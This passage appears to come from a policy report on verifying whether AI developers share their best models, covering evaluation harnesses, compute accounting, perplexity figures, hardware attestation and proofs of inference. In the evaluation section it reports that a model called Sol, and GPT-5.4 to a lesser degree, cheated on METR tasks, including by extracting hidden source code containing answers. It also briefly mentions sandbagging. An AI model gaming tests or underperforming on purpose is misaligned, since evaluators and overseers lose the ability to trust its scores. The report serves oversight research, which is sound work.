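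Using the same harness for both models removes this distortion but hides any advantage that staff get from better tools. An evaluator could therefore run two comparisons, one with the same harness to isolate the difference between the models, and one where staff and public users each use the best setup available to them. The second comparison better reflects the access gap that a sharing rule is meant to limit.

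Token budgets matter for the same reason. In the AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that such a score shows what a model can do with that harness and budget, and should not be treated as the most it can do. If the internal model benefits more from a large budget than the shared one, testing both with a small budget will make them look more alike than they are.

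Scoring can change a result even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR tested Sol, the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task disallowed. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

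| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. All three come from the same test of one model, yet the highest is about 24 times the lowest. GPT-5.4 showed the same problem on a smaller scale. Its horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating.

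Suppose the shared model in the worked example had cheated on 18 of the 144 tasks counted as its failures, and the internal model had never cheated. Counting those attempts as successes would raise the shared model's score from 52% to 58% and cut the difference from 8 points to 2, so the developer would appear to comply. METR's standard method of counting cheating as failure suits a sharing rule better, because outsiders who need a working solution gain nothing from a model that tricks the scorer. But the evaluator has to find the cheating first, and may miss more of it in one model than in the other.

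### Saturation and sandbagging

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. If the maximum is 100 and the shared model scores S, the internal model can't lead by more than 100 − S points. When the shared model scores above 95%, the test can't reveal a breach of a 5-point tolerance, however much better the internal model is. A stronger model could lead Astra by at most 0.1 points with the harness that gave Astra 99.9%, but by up to 37.3 points with the Standard harness. The harness that produces lower scores may therefore be more useful for measuring a gap.

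METR's time horizons have no fixed maximum, but its tasks can measure them reliably only up to a point, and METR considers 270 hours well beyond it. Testers therefore need to keep writing harder tasks, ideally ones that the shared model solves about half the time. They should use a third model to set the difficulty, because discarding tasks that the shared model solved in a trial run would remove some of its successes and exaggerate the gap between it and the internal model.

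Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can defeat even a well-designed test.

### Models missing from the inventory

Evaluators compare only the models they are shown. Suppose the developer in the worked example has a third model that would solve 75% of the tasks, and leaves it off the list. The developer instead presents a weaker internal model that solves 54%, compared with 52% for the shared one. If the two models again get different results on 18% of the 1,200 tasks, the interval for the difference between their scores is about −0.4 to 4.4 points. The evaluator would correctly find that these two models are within the tolerance and certify the developer, even though the developer's staff have a model 23 points better than the one outsiders can use. Adding more tasks would make the evaluator more confident in the certification without revealing the third model.

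The omission need not be deliberate. The staff who compile an inventory may not count an exploratory version such as Model 2 as a model in use.

OpenAI's pilots do little to prevent this, because the company largely decides what the assessors see. Apollo gets selected models, Transluce gets a handful, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI describes METR's scope as narrower than METR had proposed. If an employee told an Apollo assessor about another model, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and Transluce will report which of its access requests OpenAI refused. A refusal could give a regulator reason to ask more questions, though a company may also refuse for security reasons.

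Employee-like access offers a better chance of finding a model the developer hasn't shared. In October, METR asked for private interviews with staff and for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. An evaluator with that access could read internal discussions, see which models appear in the company's tools, and ask researchers which one they use for their hardest work. METR's staff at Anthropic see roughly what the risk assessment teams see, so they could still miss a model that the company had restricted to a smaller group.

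An evaluator could also check the inventory against records of internal inference. If an undeclared model handled 2% of internal requests, a random sample of 150 requests would include at least one of that model's requests about 95% of the time, since the chance of missing them all is 0.98^150, or about 5%. The check works only if the evaluator draws the sample from a complete log. A model that runs on a separate group of machines, with its own log or none, would never appear in the sample, so the evaluator would first need to know how many machines the company has and what each is doing.

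## OpenAI's computing budget: could accounting reveal a hidden model?

A developer that leaves a model off its inventory still needs chips, electricity and money to train and run it. In compute accounting, an inspector tries to detect such a model by adding up the company's computing capacity, subtracting every use the company has declared, and asking what the rest was for. OpenAI is a good test case because outsiders know more about its computing budget than about its main rivals' budgets.

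### Where the money went in 2024

Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 spending from documents that investors received in September of that year and that journalists later saw. The documents gave figures of $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The accounts spread the cost of research compute over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, Epoch combined the two into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

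Epoch then estimated how much of this went to final training runs, the runs that directly produced the models OpenAI released. To allow for the delay between training and release, it counted models that came out between roughly the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. The largest was probably GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated its training cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the rental price. The chips were Nvidia H100s, which analysts also use as a unit for comparing different chips.

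| Input for GPT-4.5 | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of run, days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million. If the three errors are independent, there is roughly an 80% chance that the true cost was between $205 million and $750 million. For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted it into dollars. Some of these estimates have even wider ranges. The one for Sora Turbo, a video generator, runs from 10^24 to 10^26 operations, a factor of 100.

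The final runs together cost about $500 million, or a tenth of the R&D total. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs of released models |
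|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is about twice that of the other two companies, but much of the difference comes from its Hailuo video models. Without them, its share would be 12.2%. Honest companies vary this much and the estimates are rough, so a regulator couldn't treat an unusually low share as a sign of a hidden model.

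The remaining 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, $4.5 billion, went to experiments, synthetic training data and models it never released. If OpenAI had trained a stronger model for its own staff, the cost would be included in that amount, which could cover about eleven runs at the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. Nothing in Epoch's work suggests that this happened. But the choice of accounting period alone could hide a run as expensive as GPT-4.5's. If Epoch had spread research costs over three years instead of two, its R&D total would have been $1 billion higher, which is twice the cost of all the final runs.

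### The compute balance

An inspector with access to a company's records would work in operations instead of dollars:

Residual = N × s × u × T − (declared training + inference + experiments)

N is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each in operations per second, u is the utilisation (the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice), and T is the length of the accounting period in seconds. A large positive residual means the company did more computing than it declared.

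Take an invented company with one million H100-class chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% utilisation. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the fleet can perform

10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^28 operations

If OpenAI secretly trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, the run would use nearly twice as many chip-hours as the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 and would cost about $690 million at $2 per chip-hour.

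| Item | Operations (× 10^27) |
|---|---|
| Capacity at 40% utilisation | 12.6 |
| Declared training | 1.0 |
| Declared inference | 6.0 |
| Declared experiments | 5.1 |
| Residual | 0.5 |

The hidden run is about 4% of the total. If the chips actually ran at 38.4% utilisation, capacity would be 12.1 and the residual would disappear, so the company could plausibly blame the gap on a small error in measuring utilisation. To catch 95% of such runs while accusing no more than 5% of honest companies, an inspector would need the whole calculation to have a standard deviation of about 1.2% of capacity.

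The same run is much harder to hide in a smaller fleet. With 200,000 chips, a company can perform about 6.2 × 10^26 operations in a 90-day quarter. The hidden run would take 80% of that, leaving little for customers or researchers, and even a 20% error wouldn't explain the gap.

Part of that contrast comes from the shorter accounting period. The run would take 20% of the smaller fleet's capacity over a full year, and 16% of the larger fleet's capacity over one quarter. Quarterly accounts make the run easier to notice if the company trains quickly. A company with a million chips could make it less noticeable by spreading it evenly over a year, at 4% of capacity per quarter, but would then wait a year for a model it could have had in three months.

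As OpenAI's compute spending grows, a training run of fixed size becomes easier to hide. At a constant $2 per chip-hour, the $690 million run would have been about 10% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The same run would be 4% of the 2025 figure and 1.4% of the 2026 figure. But the largest training runs have grown at a similar pace, so a secret run at the frontier would not necessarily be a smaller share of the budget than before.

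### How well outsiders know the fleet

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 gigawatts a year later and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the 2025 figure into computing power using the likely mix of chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

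The spending reports provide a rough check on Epoch's estimate. At $2 per chip-hour, $16 billion pays for an average of about 910,000 H100s in 2025. Epoch estimates 386,000 at the start of the year and 1.74 million at the end, which averages about 900,000 assuming steady exponential growth. The close agreement is partly luck, since a price of $1.50 would give 1.2 million and a price of $3 would give 610,000.

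These estimates are good enough to compare companies, but far too rough to detect a single training run. A company needs about 40,000 chips to perform 5 × 10^26 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, and Epoch's interval for OpenAI is more than 930,000 chips wide. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, at about 1.5 million chips, because Google divides its fleet between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

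An inspector would also have to decide whose chips to count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and Anthropic has agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Epoch's total for OpenAI excludes the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add 25%. OpenAI doesn't control those chips, but an inspector would have to confirm this. A company willing to cheat could also rent chips through an affiliate. Epoch estimates that AI chips equivalent to roughly 16 million H100s were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so 40,000 would be 0.25% of the supply.

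A regulator could make a better estimate than Epoch by using leases, electricity readings and the software records that assign jobs to chips. Because most of the chips are rented, it could also compare the developer's accounts with the cloud companies' invoices. These records would establish N and T fairly well. Utilisation is harder to establish because it depends on what each program does. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because researchers wait between runs, jobs fail and programs need debugging. A dishonest developer could report the hours of a secret run as failed jobs.

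A developer could also declare the hidden run as an experiment. If the company in the example declared 5.6 × 10^27 operations of experiments instead of 5.1 × 10^27, the residual would be zero. The inspector would then have to look inside the declared categories, starting with experiments, which took most of OpenAI's R&D money.

### Capability without much training compute

Even perfect accounts of computing would be an uncertain guide to capability, because algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. If a new method reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of five, the secret run in the example would need 10^26 operations, or 0.8% of the larger company's yearly capacity. The company has the most reason to hide a method like this, and an inspector who relied on last year's relation between compute and capability would look for a larger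 run than the one that took place.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data, can take even less compute. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, Epoch AI assumed that this later training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base model. Thirty percent of Epoch AI's highest estimate for GPT-4o is 1.5 × 10^25 operations, about 0.1% of the invented company's compute for the year. A developer could therefore declare a base model truthfully and keep secret a much more capable version that took little extra compute. Reinforcement learning may take a larger share now. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on improving the training after pretraining. However, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop if experiments are included.

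A model trained by distillation, meaning on another model's answers, may need little compute of its own, and its accounts won't include the compute used to train the other model. Denain and Wu recount Anthropic's claim that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Staff can also get better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer. This extra compute appears under inference, where it looks the same as serving customers.

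### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of its progress that doesn't depend on counting chips. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave results for the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Base models have finished pretraining but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in a test document, the tester records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms:

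L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A lower L means better predictions. OpenAI reports an L of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If L uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability these models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones.

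The figures partly solve the problem of algorithmic progress, since a better method lowers L even if the developer uses no more compute. For this reason, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considered them a better basis for limits than compute. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph also shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The public therefore learned that OpenAI had a better base model than GPT-6.2's, much as it had learned about Model 2 from Anthropic's August report.

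Outsiders can't reproduce these results. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and customers can't get the base models. The figures also can't be used in a compute balance, because they don't include the number of chips or operations. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

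Microsoft showed that companies can compare their models when, with OpenAI's permission, it tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Without a common tokenizer, comparing log-perplexities can be misleading. Suppose one model scores 0.80 with tokens that average four bytes of text, and another scores 0.90 with tokens that average five. Dividing each score by ln 2 and by the bytes per token gives 0.289 and 0.260 bits per byte, so the second model predicts the text better despite its worse log-perplexity. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting bits per byte for comparisons across companies.

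OpenAI's series may have this problem, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and critics aren't sure that the graph corrects for the change. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Perplexity also misses everything after pretraining, which is a more serious weakness for a sharing rule. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 is barely better than GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and nobody would consider the two equally capable. If the public had GPT-4 while staff used GPT-5.2, a rule based on perplexity would show almost no access gap. A regulator also can't easily decide how large a difference in L to allow, since Pachocki says it wasn't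 clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which level.

A regulator with the base weights and the test text could at least recalculate L with little compute. It would need only the probabilities the model assigns, without a harness or special prompts. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, which they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. To enforce such a limit, an inspector would again have to verify the completeness claim, that the developer had no better base model elsewhere.

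### Monitoring training runs

The best-known scheme for checking this through hardware comes from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs, and to check one another's compliance with a treaty, without seeing the developers' models or data. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a record of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large unregistered fleet.

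Under this scheme, an inspector examines a random sample of chips, which works much better than subtraction for finding a run that uses a small share of the fleet. Suppose the secret run in the example occupied 40,000 of the million chips for a year. A sample of 75 chips would include at least one record from the run about 95% of the time, even though the run would be smaller than the error in an annual balance. If the run occupied only 1% of the chips, the inspector would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance of detection.

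That calculation requires a complete register of chips, along with records that the developer can't alter, so it relies on the hardware logs and proofs of training examined in the next section. An inspector who finds a record of unfamiliar weights has grounds to demand the model for a matched evaluation, since the record alone doesn't show how capable the model is.

Later research relies less on any one technique. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A developer would have to defeat several layers at once to hide a large run. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious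 attempts to defeat them.

The accounts would also need rules about what to include. Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) that unclear counting rules create loopholes, and they propose seven principles for accounting standards. The principles are meant to make the figures harder to manipulate and consistent between companies, without discouraging developers from using compute for safety. In OpenAI's 2024 accounts, for example, even the boundary between training and research was unclear. For a sharing rule, a standard would have to say whether a model's total includes failed runs, the reinforcement learning that followed pretraining, and the training of any teacher model. It would also have to stop a company from recording a model as an experiment when it is finished and staff use it every day.

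### The share of internal inference

A secret model gives a company an advantage only if the company uses it. An inspector could therefore ask which models staff are running now, instead of trying to reconstruct how the company trained them. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models, as an average over the month before publication. Because they count any model that does privileged work, including those on public sale, a sharing rule would need a narrower version:

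Unreleased share = internal inference on unreleased models ÷ all internal inference

Suppose a company's staff and automated systems process 10 billion tokens a day, 6 billion of them with a model outsiders can't use. This 60% unreleased share strongly suggests that the company finds the model more useful than the public one for much of its work, though lower cost could also explain the preference. Either way, the share would reveal a model worth testing, even if it had been cheap to train. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily, so such a figure would probably have drawn attention to it before the August report.

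The result depends on the unit. Charnock and colleagues allow operations, chip-hours or tokens. If an unreleased model handles 20% of tokens but needs five times as much computing per token as the others, its share of operations is

(0.2 × 5) ÷ (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 56%

A regulator should ask for both figures, since a large model used sparingly would look unimportant if measured only in tokens. Daily figures would also be better than a monthly average, which reacts slowly. If a new model began doing 90% of internal work three days before the end of a 30-day period, its average share for the period would be only 9%.

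A developer could manipulate the unreleased model's share of tokens without hiding anything. If researchers use an unreleased model for 1 billion tokens a day and a public one for another billion, the unreleased share is 50%. Giving the public model another 8 billion tokens of routine work, such as checking computer logs, would cut that share to 10% without changing the researchers' advantage. Separate figures for AI research and other privileged work would prevent this. They still wouldn't cover machines missing from the logs, so the compute balance is more useful here for checking that the logs cover the whole fleet than for finding a training run.

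### Trade secrets

Developers can reasonably object that all these figures are commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of how a company allocates its computing could reveal its research strategy, and might alert competitors to a new pretraining run long before release. If a developer publicly disclosed a large shift towards internal use, rivals might feel pressure to speed up their own automated research, which would be a poor result for a rule meant to prevent a dangerous concentration of power.

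One proposal is for developers to publish only normalised or high-level summaries, and give sensitive details such as chip-hours to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. Only inspectors need absolute numbers, to calculate how much computing is unaccounted for. Whether a regulator can demand these numbers depends on the law in each jurisdiction.

OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity figures also weakens the objection somewhat. The company acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded that such figures can't be very sensitive. One company's choice doesn't prove this for others, and OpenAI may have been happy to publish a graph that showed rapid improvement. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may have kept Anthropic from immediately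 doing the same, because the company had just sold shares to the public and its communications were restricted until 14 December.

Confidential reporting leaves rivals and the public dependent on the regulator's judgement. A regulator could keep the totals secret and publish only a finding, such as whether a developer's unreleased share had exceeded 25%. If it had, competitors would still learn that the developer had a model its own staff preferred to anything on sale.

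## Attested audits: proving which weights were tested and served

Under confidential reporting, rivals have to take a regulator's word about a developer's models. Cryptography could let them check for themselves whether the model on sale is the one an auditor tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would let every customer do this while keeping the developer's weights and the auditor's questions secret. The researchers built a small prototype.

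### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight in a model's file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find a second file with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of its weights therefore commits itself to one exact model without revealing it.

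A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the message and whether it has changed since.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory and is designed to stop even the machine's administrators from reading or changing what runs inside. The hardware also holds a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract, and uses it to sign a report containing the hash of the software in the enclave. This is called attestation.

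### From the test to the customer's answer

An attested audit combines these tools in five steps.

1. The developer publishes the hash of its weights. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. An enclave starts up with publicly available software and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a report with the software's hash and the enclave's public key, so both sides can confirm that they are dealing with a genuine enclave running the right program.
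3. The developer encrypts its weights for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test. Neither can read the other's files.
4. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their hashes and runs the test. The hardware signs a statement linking the score to those hashes, and the enclave posts it in a public log.
5. When a customer later sends a request, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the audited one. The customer gets the answer with a signed statement that links it to the model and its score.

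A rival with a paid account gains the most from attestation. The statistical tests for commercial APIs require a trusted copy of the model, which a rival doesn't have, but with attestation the rival needs only the published hash. The developer also can't substitute a weaker model for a few requests undetected, which is hard to catch statistically, because the substitute's first answer would arrive without a valid statement.

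But the weight hash doesn't cover everything that affects capability. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, would have the same weight hash despite their different classifiers. A sharing rule would need the signed statement to cover classifiers, hidden instructions and settings too. Harmless changes to the weights, such as the common practice of compressing them to save memory, also produce a new hash. Schnabl and colleagues handle compression by having an enclave do it and sign a statement that the compressed file came from the original.

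The design also makes a matched evaluation harder in two ways. First, the audit code returns a single overall result, so a regulator would get one total for the internal model and another for the shared one. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, but it would need audit code that runs both models and reports how often only one of them succeeds. Second, nobody outside the enclave reads the models' transcripts. Cheating can distort a score badly, as it did in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the auditor would need either a reliable automatic check for cheating or permission to take transcripts out.

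### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. They tested only the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit in memory. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for AI.

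| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for the ordinary processor without the enclave. Most of the slowdown comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, and the enclave itself reduces speed by only about 10%. An attempt that needs 200,000 output tokens, as in the earlier example of an outside researcher, would take about 30 hours in the enclave and less than 17 minutes on the GPU.

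If a developer submitted a compressed copy of its internal model but the full version of its shared model, an audit under a sharing rule could understate the gap between them by several points. In the enclave, the uncompressed model scored 7.5 points higher than the compressed one, partly because it also had a larger context. Chance also affects scores. On a third setup, with more processor cores, the same compressed model scored 48.6%, which is 4 points below its score on the ordinary processor. That difference alone exceeds the 3-point tolerance used in earlier examples.

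Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version on suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times normal inference. In 2025 such an enclave could use only one GPU, which ruled out models too large for a single chip. *Cove*, a later paper on audits among parties that distrust one another, criticises existing schemes because they need a new protocol for each kind of audit. A regulator that tests cyber skills one month and AI research skills the next would want to avoid that work.

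Everyone involved also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, since a faulty or deliberately rigged chip could sign false statements. Running the same audit on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which signature to trust, but it would also increase the risk of theft, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak the weights. Researchers have published physical attacks on trusted hardware, and manufacturers respond partly by limiting what they promise, as Nvidia did when it excluded "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100's protections, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

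Physical attacks are more worrying for a sharing rule than for most uses of enclaves. A bank that rents a server mainly fears outsiders and the cloud company's staff. Under a sharing rule, the potential attacker is the developer, which may own the building and have months to work on the machines. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) sees promise in trusted hardware but considers it unclear whether its security assumptions are acceptable.

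### What Apple's system attests

Apple already uses attestation in a large commercial service, Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the hashes of all code that runs on the servers in a log whose entries it can't remove without detection. Each server attests to its code, and the user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose code matches the log. Apple also promises to publish the software within 90 days so researchers can inspect it.

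Apple's attestation for Private Cloud Compute establishes that a certified server is running a published version of Apple's software. It is meant to protect users' data, for example by showing that the software does not keep their requests. Apple protects model files against tampering in the same way as code, but its commitment to publish hashes refers to code and doesn't mention weights. Researchers can test the software on their own computers using demonstration models, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. The attestation also doesn't link a model to a test score. To use such a system for a sharing rule, a regulator would have to require weight hashes in the log and an audit result for each hash.

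In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. The new servers combine Intel processors, a Google security chip and Nvidia GPUs, which Nvidia says are from its Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's. Apple calls the system the first complete one of its kind that can operate at global scale, though it planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. A commercial service of this size suggests that attestation need not be as slow as it was in the Cambridge prototype.

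To avoid relying on one manufacturer, Apple also requires attestation from at least two independent suppliers for components that could leak user data. A sharing rule would need a similar safeguard wherever a developer makes its own chips. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and designs the TPU chips that run them. Google explains that servers can join its private AI service only after their attestation passes a check, and noze quotes the company as saying that it compares the attestation with "internal reference values". Outsiders who relied on that check would be trusting Google while trying to inspect it.

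### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof establishes a model's identity without relying on trusted hardware. It lets the developer prove that the committed weights produce a given answer from a given input, without revealing the weights. The developer's computer translates each step of the calculation into equations and generates a short proof that they all hold. A customer can check the proof in seconds, and tampering with a chip would not help the developer forge one.

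Generating the proof takes far longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system taking 388 seconds to prove one run of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The *zkGPT* system of Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object that earlier systems proved only a single token or some parts of the calculation, and present what they call the first efficient proofs of complete answers.

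| Model | Reported proving speed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 388 seconds for one run | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute | Gailly and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | Gailly and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | 53 tokens a second, unconfirmed | The company Attestable, quoted by noze |

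At 86 tokens a minute, proving a 200,000-token attempt would take almost 39 hours, which is slower than running Llama in the Cambridge enclave. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens a minute by dividing the work among several machines, so a developer could speed up the proof by using more hardware.

The claim for Gemma 4 would change this assessment if it were confirmed. It comes from Attestable, an Israeli start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and shares no founders with the Cambridge team. The company labels its results alpha and limits the context to 16,000 tokens. noze notes that, as of 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system, published how much memory it needs or given outsiders a way to rerun the tests. Other researchers were more cautious. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) called zero-knowledge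 proofs infeasible for large models, and *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) still described the size of language models as an obstacle to proving a complete calculation.

A developer could use a much faster method if it were willing to reveal a few weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the developer commit to every intermediate value in a calculation and then reveal only those along one path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. But the proof includes the weights on that path, so someone who requested enough proofs might collect a useful part of the model.

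### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor who already has a trusted copy of the model can rerun some of the developer's work, but random word choice and small rounding differences between machines can change the output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model was asked the same question 1,000 times with randomness switched off and still gave 80 different answers.

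Their method fixes the random numbers in advance. Many systems choose each token by adding random noise to the model's score for every candidate and taking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the noise and T is the temperature, which controls how much the noise matters. If the provider and the auditor use the same seed, a number that determines all the noise, they should choose the same token.

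Suppose T is 1 and the model scores tokens A, B and C at 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0. The seed gives noise of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the totals are 2.1, 2.3 and −0.8, and the model should choose B. If the provider returned A, its total falls short of B's by only 0.2, which rounding might explain. If it returned C, the shortfall is 3.1, which points to a different model or settings. The auditor averages these shortfalls over many tokens and compares the average with that of known honest systems.

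In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly, although small changes in settings took more tokens to detect or went undetected when the provider and the auditor used different GPUs. Checking an answer is often three to five times faster than generating it, because the auditor can process the finished answer all at once.

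Sampling works well against occasional substitution. If a provider used another model for 20% of its answers, a random sample of 14 answers would include at least one substitute about 96% of the time. To detect it, the auditor would need each answer to be long enough to judge on its own.

Recomputation can also catch errors that a weight hash misses. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that prevented its service from choosing the most likely tokens. Answers deteriorated for weeks before the company noticed, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A hash check would have passed because the weights were correct.

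A rival can't use this method directly on a closed model because it has no copy of the model to run. An auditor could apply the method on the developer's premises or in an enclave and publish the result. The developer would also have to record its seeds and settings, which an API customer normally doesn't see.

### The model on another machine

Like the statistical tests and matched evaluations, these methods examine only models the developer has put forward. If a developer attests model A while its researchers use a better model, B, on another machine, every signed statement about A is still true.

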